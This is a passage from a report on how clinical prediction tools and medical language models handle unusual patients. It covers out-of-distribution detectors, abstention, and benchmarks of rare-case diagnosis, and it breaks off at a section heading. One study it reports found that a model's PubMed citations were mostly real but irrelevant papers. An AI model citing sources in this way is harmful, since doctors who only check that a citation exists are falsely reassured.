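The most direct approach is to measure the distance between a patient's inputs and those of the development patients. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts differences in standard deviations and allows for inputs that tend to rise and fall together. If a patient is *z*₁ and *z*₂ standard deviations from the average on two inputs with a correlation of *ρ*, her distance *d* is given by

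*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

For example, creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so their correlation might be 0.8. A patient who is 2 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient who is 2 above average on creatinine and 2 below on urea has a distance of 6.3, although neither result is unusual alone. Other detectors measure the distance from a patient to their nearest neighbours in the development data instead of to the average.

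If the record has no transplant field, the invented recipient's distance is short because her recorded data are ordinary. Adding a field that is positive for 0.2% of patients puts her 22 standard deviations from the average on that input alone, and the detector would certainly flag her. But it would also flag a patient who was positive for any other field that rare, including one unrelated to the heart. If a record had 500 such fields and they were independent, 63% of patients would be positive for at least one.

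An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It rebuilds records well when they follow the patterns in the development data, such as creatinine and urea rising together. It makes larger errors on records that break those patterns, and the size of the errors is the unfamiliarity score. Developers can train an autoencoder once and send it to other hospitals without sharing any patient's data.

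Detectors can also use disagreement, which is how much the predictions of several models differ for one patient, much as in the retraining experiments. This works well for models that outline organs or tumours on scans. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which disagreement between networks was the most reliable sign of a bad outline, but notes that training several networks takes a lot of computing. Distance scores may need less. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, found that two scores based on the Mahalanobis distance were competitive with disagreement at ranking failures within each hospital.

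Disagreement between models has been less useful for patient records. Ulmer and colleagues removed whole groups from the development data, such as patients with epilepsy, kidney failure or thyroid disorders, and then tested whether the models were less certain about them. None of the uncertainty measures they tested, including disagreement, reliably identified these patients. Only newborns, whose data differed most from everyone else's, were easy to detect. Disagreement probably failed partly because models trained on the same patients can all make the same mistakes.

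Another approach is to make small changes to the input, such as tilting an X-ray by 15 degrees, and measure how much the model's output or internal representation changes. A large change suggests that the result depends on details that should not matter.

### Which unfamiliar patients the detectors find

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná compared 24 detectors on two collections of intensive-care records. The table shows some of the AUROCs for one collection of 18,180 patients. In the first column, the unfamiliar patients came from the other collection. In the second, the familiar patients had started in the cardiovascular unit and the unfamiliar ones had started elsewhere. In the third, the familiar patients were over 70 and the unfamiliar ones were younger.

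| Detector | Other collection | Other first unit | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.997 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Model confidence | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The two collections in the first column were easy to tell apart, which makes the near-perfect results less impressive. Ulmer and colleagues plotted an earlier version of them and found almost no overlap. The transplant recipient is more like the patients in the other two columns, because she attends the same hospital as everyone else and has the same tests. An AUROC near 0.5 can be acceptable, though. Many patients of 65 have much the same data as patients of 75, and a warning would be pointless if the model works equally well for both.

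A detector that finds one kind of oddity may miss another. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on images with unfamiliar features, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. Most detectors performed better when the mark was similar in colour to the area the model had learned to examine. For a model that classifies reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. The researchers ruled out other differences between the images as the cause by recolouring objects in the photographs. They think this happens because colour already varied a lot in the model's internal representation of the development images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to kinds of difference that are already common.

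### Dutch heart-valve patients grouped by similarity

Finding unfamiliar patients is useful only if the model does worse on them. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a new aortic valve inserted through a catheter. The model predicted death within 30 days, which occurred in 3.3% of the patients. The researchers built it on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, using each hospital as the test site in turn. An autoencoder scored every patient's similarity to the development data, and anyone less similar than 90% of the development patients counted as unfamiliar.

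They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. Lower scores are better. Like overall accuracy, the overall Brier score is a weighted average of the results for familiar and unfamiliar patients, and it can mislead in either direction. Suppose a model scores 0.030 both in internal validation and for familiar patients at every hospital. If 40% of patients at a new hospital are unfamiliar and the score for them is 0.045, the overall score is 0.036, which makes the model look worse than it is for most patients. If only 5% are unfamiliar but their score is 0.050, the overall score is 0.031, which almost hides the model's worse performance for them.

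In the Dutch data, the model performed clearly worse overall at Hospital 4, which had 2,005 patients, than in internal validation. Most of the gap reflected differences between patients, so the overall result alone did not show that the model failed to transfer. When the researchers gave more weight to patients who resembled the development data, the gap shrank or disappeared. Error rose gradually as similarity fell, then sharply in the least similar tenth of patients. Hospital 4's patients differed noticeably from the others. For example, 65% were in the second most severe of four classes of heart-failure symptoms, compared with 34% to 52% elsewhere.

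Hospital 2, with 2,203 patients, was the only one where ordinary external validation showed no such gap. The model still did markedly worse on unfamiliar patients there, as it did at all five hospitals, but Hospital 2 had too few of these patients to affect the overall score much.

Part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar patients may come from the Brier score itself. A model that correctly gives everyone a risk of *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.029 when 3% of patients die and 0.074 when 8% do. If unfamiliar patients died more often, their score would be worse even if their predicted risks were correct. However, the AUROC also differed between the groups, and it does not depend on the death rate in this way. A tenth of Hospital 4's patients is about 200 people, of whom only 8 would have died at the hospital's average rate, so a sharp rise in that tenth alone could be partly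 due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a similar pattern at all five hospitals.

The autoencoder uses only the inputs, so its similarity score cannot detect when patients with the same recorded characteristics have a different risk. This may have happened at Hospital 5, where matching patients to the development data left much of the gap in place. After matching, 2.8% of them died, compared with 3.4% in the development data. Chance could also explain this difference, because with 1,672 patients the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. Similarly, the autoencoder would miss the transplant recipient's transplant if nobody had recorded it.

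A model may work well for an unusual patient. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks outlined some scans from unfamiliar sources well and failed on some from familiar sources. A hospital therefore needs to know how often a tool's warnings coincide with wrong answers, as well as with unusual patients.

### Whether warnings catch wrong answers

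Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, tested a warning based on how much a network's internal representation of a chest X-ray changes when the image is rotated. They rotated 42,918 X-rays by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, added up how far each rotation moved the representation, and sorted the X-rays by this total into four groups of roughly equal size. They then tested three models on four diagnoses in each group.

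The models missed disease most often in the least stable group. The best model's sensitivity for a collapsed lung was 83% in the most stable group and 54% in the least stable, after adjustment for how common the condition was. Average confidence was higher in the least stable group (90% versus 77%), so a warning based on low confidence would not have flagged that group. The AUROC was also higher there (0.89 versus 0.84).

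These results fit together if most of the least stable X-rays were normal. The model gave nearly all of them low probabilities, which was usually right, but this put many of the diseased ones below the 50% cut-off. For fluid around the lungs, Shu and colleagues' averages imply that about 7% of the least stable X-rays showed the condition, and that the model was wrong about roughly 6% of all X-rays in that group. In the second most stable group, about 30% showed it and the model was wrong about roughly a quarter of the group. Instability was therefore a warning that the model might miss a disease, but not that its answer was more likely to be wrong. Because the model still ranked the unstable X-rays well, a lower cut-off for them might recover many of the missed cases.

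A more familiar safeguard is the saliency map, a heatmap that shows which parts of an image contributed most to a model's output. Hospitals display these maps hoping that doctors will notice if the model relied on the wrong area. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on ChestX-ray14. They tested them on other patients from the original hospital and on patients at Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so the study had many errors on which to test the maps.

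The researchers measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and whether that separated correct findings from wrong ones. For one of the two networks, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Test site | Model confidence | Concentration of the map on the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Stanford | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Hanoi | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The maps were no better than chance at the first two sites. They were somewhat informative in Hanoi, but adding them to a detector that already used confidence and stability made it worse. At the original hospital, findings with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong, given the model's confidence, so the combined detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed. Across both networks and all sites, the data rule out an AUROC improvement of more than 0.011 from adding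 the maps to a detector set up at the original hospital. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that this evidence is usually in the chest too. They did not test whether radiologists could learn more from the maps by looking at them.

Confidence was the best signal overall, even though it measures familiarity badly. This is because many errors involve ordinary patients whose results fall close to the cut-off, and low confidence identifies these patients. It is less likely to help when a patient's result is far from the cut-off for the wrong reason.

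With cut-offs chosen at the original hospital, the same network detected 42% of patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) there but fewer than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well by their likelihood of oedema, so adjusting the cut-off on a local sample would help them more than warnings about individual patients would.

### The trade between answers and errors

A hospital can set a model to give no output when a warning score is too high. This is called abstention, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces it to the "reject option" that Chow described in 1970. A stricter cut-off prevents more errors but also withholds more correct answers.

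Chapagai and colleagues' results from Hanoi show that discarding a model's less confident findings can also remove many correct ones. One network produced 1,160 findings, of which 656 were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered the share of wrong findings from 57% to 42%. Those percentages imply that this would remove about 412 wrong findings and 168 correct ones, a third of all the correct findings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well a radiologist would do without the model, and on how much harm a missed finding causes compared with a false alarm.

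In principle, if leaving a doctor to decide without the model does a tenth as much harm as a wrong answer, the cut-off is 10%, and the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is higher. But this rule requires the true chance of error. A model that puts the transplant recipient's risk at 2% would calculate a 2% chance that "no heart attack" is wrong, so it would answer even if the true risk were above 10%.

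Calculations of this kind also tend to assume that doctors decide as well after an abstention as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), in which 259 clinicians chose treatments for written cases of acute breathing failure. A model gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, it withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and stated that it deferred to the clinician.

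| For the predictions selected for withholding | No AI | AI shown | AI withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, or paid more attention to the diseases with a displayed prediction. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. The clinicians also knew they were not treating live patients. Even so, a hospital should not assume that abstention is harmless, particularly for a patient whose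 heart attack is easy to miss.

### Who is left without an answer

Whether the model abstains most often for rare patients depends on which warning score it uses. If it abstains when its confidence is low, it will always answer for the transplant recipient, because its confidence is 98%. If it abstains when a patient is unfamiliar, and its inputs include a transplant field, it may abstain for every recipient. That would protect them from its mistake about chest pain, but it would also withhold the model's output when a high troponin result makes that output useful.

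Scores based on uncertainty in the data also tend to exclude small groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* says that a model with a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, because there is less evidence about them. It proposes making predictions for these subgroups consistent with the broader groups they belong to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This could help if a small group resembles the larger one. For the transplant recipient, the broader group might be breathless women in their fifties, and using that group's risk would repeat the original error.

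In real data, warnings can be more common for some groups of patients than for others. In Shu and colleagues' study, Black patients accounted for 20% of the least stable X-rays and 14% of the most stable ones, while Hispanic patients accounted for 9% and 4%. Patients in the least stable group were also 11 years younger on average, so the warnings did not simply flag old or frail patients.

Refusals can also affect people for whom the model works well. Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 patients in *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* and labelled 36% of rural patients and 13% of patients at major hospitals as highly uncertain. The model was right for 86% of the rural patients and 83% of the others. The researchers deliberately made rural records less complete, so the figures don't describe real hospitals, but they show how a rule could withhold an equally accurate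 model from one group.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the result as a two-track process, in which some people get decisions made with AI and others get unaided ones, and warns that this can widen existing gaps in accuracy. The unaided track isn't necessarily worse. A transplant recipient may be better off with a cardiologist who has never seen the model's output, but she would be worse off if the refusal only sent her to the back of a queue.

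Frequent refusals also make each refusal less informative. If a detector flags 10% of 10,000 emergency patients, it produces 1,000 warnings. Even if all 20 transplant recipients are flagged, they account for only 2% of the warnings. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in the previous 49 may not look closely at the next. A warning that names the unfamiliar input, such as "heart transplant", would be easier to act on than a score.

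### The proposal to check each image before using a device

Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes making a similarity check available for every patient whose scan or X-ray an AI device will process. Before using the device, the hospital would send the image to software that compares it with the images used to train and test the device. If the image were an outlier, the physician could avoid the device, ask for a further check of its output, or use it but trust it less. The scheme would be voluntary, and manufacturers would not have to publish their data.

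The similarity score would combine how similar the image is to the training images as a whole, what share of them it closely resembles, how similar it is to the testing images as a whole, and how closely it matches any single testing image. The testing images would count for more because the manufacturer has measured the device's performance on them. Paragon Health Institute argues that the score would give a physician more information than a description of the patients' age, sex and race. A collection can include people from every demographic group and still contain images that look much alike.

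The Dutch results support the basic idea, since error was highest among the patients least similar to the development data. But Paragon Health Institute reports no test of its own proposal. It acknowledges that an outlier flag does not predict a failure, and that researchers still have to determine how much dissimilarity should trigger one. To protect trade secrets and keep costs down, it proposes comparing general visual features instead of those a particular device uses. General features could trigger warnings about differences that don't affect the device and miss subtle ones that do. Anthony and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of features matters a great deal.

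The check would not help the hypothetical transplant recipient, because the emergency department's model uses her medical record and the proposal covers only images. Even on a chest X-ray, the most visible trace of her operation might be the wires in her breastbone, which many other heart-surgery patients also have.

Advice to trust an output less is also hard to follow without knowing how much less. Manufacturers could make the advice more precise by grouping their testing images by similarity, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did with the heart-valve patients, and publishing the error rate for each group. A physician would then learn, for example, that the device was wrong about 4% of typical images and 15% of images as unusual as the current patient's. The pilot that Paragon Health Institute suggests at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs 1,380 health facilities, could be large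 enough to collect these figures. The error rates would be least certain for the most unusual images, because there would be few of those images to test.

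## Tests of language models on rare and atypical cases

A manufacturer can publish error rates for unusual patients only if it knows which patients it used to build and test its product. Developers of general language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have no such list of patients. A doctor can ask these models any question about any patient. The models learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing that includes medical articles and case reports. The companies do not publish the collection's full contents, and it is not a sample of patients from any hospital or period.

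A language model has no defined validation population, so evaluators rely on its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. The score is still an average, and only over the cases somebody chose. Exam questions tend to describe textbook patients, while published diagnostic puzzles more often involve rare diseases and unusual presentations. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, point out that the puzzles are also highly curated and dense with information because they are meant to teach. Scores on either kind of case don't show how often a model would be wrong about breathless patients in an emergency department.

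### Published puzzles and undiagnosed patients

Language models do much better than general physicians on the hardest published cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed puzzling cases from a Boston hospital since 1923. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of them into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case and reveals only what the doctor or first model requests, inventing plausible results for tests that the article did not mention. A third model grades the final diagnosis.

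Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience solved 20% of the cases, and OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6%. Microsoft's system has one model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom must challenge the leading diagnosis. It solved 80%, or 85.5% when cost mattered less. *Science* published the study in October 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) gives the system's accuracy in the study as more than twice that of general physicians. In practice, generalists would refer many of these patients to specialists, so the comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage.

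The margin is narrower for real patients. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for 65.8% of them, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two senior physicians. The researchers picked the patients at random, so probably few of them were rare cases. On separate teaching cases, an earlier version of the model listed a median of 92% of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than the doctors' result. For the invented transplant recipient, that measure matters more than overall accuracy.

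Buckley and colleagues tested CaBot, a system running on GPT-5.4, on the referral letters of 72 patients who were still undiagnosed after extensive tests. Its first choice was right for 35 of them (48.6%). For 46 of the 72, however, the diagnosis counted as correct was one that experts had suggested after reviewing the records, and some of the letters already mentioned the answer. In 26 cases where the letter did not mention it, CaBot's first choice was right six times (23.1%). That rate is useful for patients nobody else had diagnosed, but a doctor who relied on the first choice would be wrong about three times out of four.

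Models built for rare diseases do even better on those diseases. *RareLens* (2026) compares one with 11 general models on 8,567 cases, for which the models proposed an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per case. The specialised model included the right diagnosis in its first five in 79.6% of cases at the first visit and in 96.1% once test results were available. In ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), researchers from OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital describe 18 patients with long-unsolved conditions for whom a model proposed a diagnosis that experts and a laboratory then confirmed. These cases don't show how often a model succeeds. However, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) cites a benchmark in which language models were less accurate than traditional rare-disease software.

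The newest models name the right diagnosis more often than they complete the work behind it. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scores models on the diagnosis, on the questions they have to ask and on the clinical actions they have to take, then counts the cases in which everything was correct and complete. These are some of the results from September 2026:

| Model | Diagnosis | Required questions | Required actions | Everything correct and complete |
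|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 76.5% | 53.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini (an older, small model) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 6.6% | 0.6% |

The newer models do clearly better than the older ones in every column. But when a model reaches the right diagnosis without asking a required question, it may be right partly because the patient is typical.

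An April 2026 study found a similar gap. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 standard cases, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. With full information, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that they failed to produce an appropriate list of alternative diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

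### Cases altered so that the familiar answer is wrong

Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for people's tendency to stick to a familiar solution when the problem has changed. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models for this effect with 5,383 pairs of cases. They started from cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely. A language model then replaced the findings that pointed to the correct disease with findings that pointed to its rival, and left the rest unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1% of them.

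For every 100 pairs of original and altered cases, GPT-5 solved 54 of the originals. In the altered versions of those 54, it kept the old diagnosis 28 times (52%), switched to the new correct one 16 times and gave some other answer 10 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis in 61% of the altered versions of cases it had solved, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43%.

These percentages overstate how much of the problem is habit, because a model that could not tell the two diseases apart and picked one at random would also keep the old diagnosis half the time. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning ignored the decisive finding. In others, it acknowledged the finding but analysed it too little, or explained it away and kept the first diagnosis.

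Larger models were no more resistant, and two of the most accurate, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had some of the highest trap rates. The three commercial models tested date from 2025, so the result may not hold for their successors. Chen and colleagues lowered a mid-sized model's trap rate from 43% to 34% by making it look for findings that separate the candidate diseases and penalise any disease whose expected signs were missing. The share of pairs in which it solved both cases doubled, from 12% to 24%. The model had first practised on cases from the same collection, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

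### New information and unfamiliar wording

In a script concordance test, the test-taker learns a new fact about a case and judges how much it should raise or lower the likelihood of a diagnosis. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) introduced 750 such questions. Models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families often did worse than senior residents (doctors well into their specialist training). AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. The study predates the current models.

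*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, July 2026) reports a longer test of the same ability in 32 newer models, using 20 complicated cases of blood cancer. Each case runs from an outpatient visit through a hospital stay to a long-term treatment plan. In each of these three rounds, the model requests information one item at a time and then commits to a diagnosis and treatment.

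The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. The share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 48.7% in the first round to 41.6% in the third. That fall is partly due to the marking, because the last round requires an exact molecular subtype and many models named the right disease but not the right subtype. By the end, models had not corrected 212 (65.6%) of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right.

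Newer models were better at correcting their early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while the small open model Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Good models differed from bad ones mostly in how much information they requested. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often leaving genetic results unread.

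Rewording a case can make language models less accurate even when the facts do not change. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in three ways: as a clinician would, as a patient worried about money and work, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. All 12 models tested were less accurate with the patients' versions. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's version, 54.6% for the first patient's and 53.1% for the second's. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", but most of the models chose a different dementia that causes hallucinations.

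Tone may not be the only cause, because the patients' versions were also more than twice as long and usually added details, though neither difference explained the gap when Singh and colleagues tested them separately. The models were open ones with 3 to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Within that range, bigger models were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones when the voice changed. Asking a model to rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary before answering roughly halved the gap, but the summaries sometimes contained invented details.

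### Not knowing a disease and not noticing a misfit

A language model can miss an unusual patient's diagnosis because it lacks information about the disease, or because it diagnoses a common disease despite findings that do not fit. The rare-disease results suggest that the first problem is shrinking. Larger training collections, literature searches and specialised models all address it directly.

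Better medical knowledge helps less with the second kind of failure. Chen and colleagues used only 49 common diseases, which GPT-5's training surely covered, yet the model still missed or dismissed the finding that should have changed its answer. Braitsch and colleagues similarly attribute failures in blood cancer cases to poor information-seeking rather than missing medical knowledge. Their results for the Claude models suggest that this kind of failure is becoming less common too, although six and eight early errors are very few to judge by.

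For the transplant recipient, a language model has one clear advantage over the emergency department's model. It can find "heart transplant" anywhere in her notes without needing a field for it, and its training data almost certainly includes the fact that transplanted hearts lack the nerves that carry pain. If its assessment of her were wrong, the more likely reason would be that it took "no chest pain" and an unremarkable ECG as signs of a harmless cause, without connecting them with the transplant. If nobody had recorded the transplant, the model would have to prompt for that history. This is an inference from tests on other patients. Chen and colleagues say the effect in rare diseases and complex comorbidities is still largely unexplored.

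### Confidence and agreement as warning signs

The simplest warning sign is a language model's stated confidence. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, prompted a small model for the probability that its diagnosis was right. The output was 0.95 or 1.0 in more than 60% of cases. With so many ties, a hospital could not have picked out the more confident half of the diagnoses to accept. The probability that the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis was not much better. Accepting the half with the highest values raised accuracy only from 84% to 90%.

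Asking the same question several times works better. A diagnosis is more likely to be right if five separate attempts all reach it, and in the same set of cases, the half with the most agreement was 98.9% correct. Repetition is a good way to expose guessing. In a harder set of 225 cases from many specialties, the model was wrong on all five attempts in 31 cases, and in 23 of those it gave five different diagnoses, which would have warned a reader. But repetition does not expose a systematic error, because the model makes the same mistake each time. When Qiu and colleagues removed scan results from the records of liver-cancer patients, the model repeated some of its wrong diagnoses in all five attempts.

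In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026), Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi questioned whether consistent answers have good reasons behind them. They asked six models 150 exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer, then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The more consistently a model answered a question, the less its answer tended to depend on the concepts it cited (correlation −0.47).

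Agreement between different models had a similar weakness. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average they shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. As with the retrained risk models, they could also agree because they made the same mistake.

The removal test is harsh, though, because a well-supported answer would often stay the same when one concept is removed. A patient with four signs of appendicitis still has appendicitis if the question mentions only three. That may be why correct answers depended on the cited concepts less than incorrect ones did (21% against 40%). The low overlap between models is also less striking given that a single model, asked the same question again, repeated only about 3% to 14% of its own list. The study shows that agreement does not guarantee sound reasoning, but it can't show how often the reasoning was unsound. Most of the models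 were small, and none was a leading commercial model of 2026.

Checking a model's sources is a possible safeguard, but not if the model cites them from memory. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) asked models to support their statements about rare nerve and muscle diseases with article numbers from PubMed, an index of medical research. Only 15.3% of the articles Claude Opus 4.6 cited were relevant. Most of the rest were real papers on unrelated subjects, so a doctor who only confirmed that an article existed would be falsely reassured.

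### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues proposed a different signal, based on whether the model has gathered enough evidence for any diagnosis. When the model is ready to answer, their system hides the model's reasoning and diagnosis so that a persuasive explanation cannot influence the rating that follows. The same model then sees only the history, examination, laboratory results and scans, and rates this evidence on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The system takes the probability the model assigns to each level, corrects for levels the model favours even when shown a blank record, and averages the result into a score between 0 and 1.

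The table shows how often the model was right overall, and how often it was right in the half of the cases that each signal ranked highest:

| Cases | All cases | Top half by evidence score | Top half by agreement over five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 common acute illnesses | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 599 cases of acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| 274 cases from many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | 63.1% (225 of the cases) |

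For common illnesses, the evidence score works as well as five attempts and takes about a fifth of the computation. Neither signal is adequate across specialties, partly because the model had only 4 billion parameters. When a larger model made the diagnoses, the half with the highest evidence scores was 86.1% correct, still short of the 95% the researchers required.

An experiment on liver cancer comes closest to testing the problem of rare patients. Among 181 patients, the model was correct for 98.9% of the half with the highest evidence scores, but every patient in that half had the more common of two cancers. When the researchers added more patients, many of them with the rarer cancer, accuracy in the top half fell to 88.3%. The model had counted evidence as sufficient for every patient if it would settle the diagnosis for a typical one.

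Qiu and colleagues therefore want each hospital to test the system on 120 to 300 of its own patients first. The system would accept diagnoses without review only if the lower confidence limit for their accuracy reached 95%. Otherwise it would make five attempts or send every case to a clinician. This gives a language model the validation population it lacked, but average accuracy can still hide errors on rare patients. If 0.2% of patients have transplanted hearts, a sample of 300 will probably contain none. The invented patient's ECG and first troponin test could still receive a high evidence score, because they would be enough for most people with her recorded findings.

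## Evidence from the single patient, similar records and mechanism

A doctor who doubts a model's output for the heart-transplant recipient can look for evidence in how the patient responds to a treatment, in the records of similar patients, or in what doctors know about transplanted hearts. The value of that evidence depends on whether the doctor is trying to diagnose her condition, predict its course, or estimate what a treatment would change. A model that diagnoses or predicts well can still mislead a doctor about the effect of a treatment.

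### Predicting an outcome and predicting a benefit

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with Jane, an invented 65-year-old woman with diabetes and raised blood pressure. The researchers built models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from British general-practice records. An ordinary model put Jane's risk at 15.32% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.68% with them. The second figure is probably higher because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk, partly for reasons the other inputs don't capture. That would make taking the drugs a good input for prediction, but anyone who used the two figures as treatment advice would conclude that the drugs harm her. When the researchers instead fixed the drugs' effect at a value from earlier research, Jane's estimated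 risk was 17.25% without them and 12.79% with them.

At her next visit, this correction counts the drugs' effect twice, once for the drugs themselves and once for the lower blood pressure they produced. If they lower her systolic pressure from 140 to 120, the corrected model estimates her risk at 11.05%. Sperrin and colleagues avoid the double counting by always entering her blood pressure from before treatment.

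Such a model applies the average drug effect in other people to Jane's own starting risk, which is often reasonable. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in all people, whatever their starting risk, it prevents 5 per 100 people at 20% risk and 1 per 100 at 4% risk, so a risk model helps to find those who gain most. But *Precision medicine in sepsis* (Martin-Loeches and Zhang, 2026) points out that a high risk does not show that a treatment works better in that kind of patient. In someone with an unusual disease, the drug might prevent half of heart attacks or none.

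Using an accurate outcome model to choose treatment can even harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. The hospital predicts survival from tumour growth rate and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

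Suppose, with invented figures, that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but makes no difference for those with slow-growing tumours, 70% of whom survive either way. The two groups are the same size, and the hospital used to treat everyone. It then follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, because their predicted outlook is poor. More of them die, which raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

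A rare comorbidity can trigger the same process. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts stem-cell transplant recipients have less than a 10% chance of surviving severe lung failure. The hospital therefore stops offering them ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Their survival gets worse, and because none of them receives ECMO, nobody notices if improved technology would now save them.

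### What the AI Clinician learned from past prescribing

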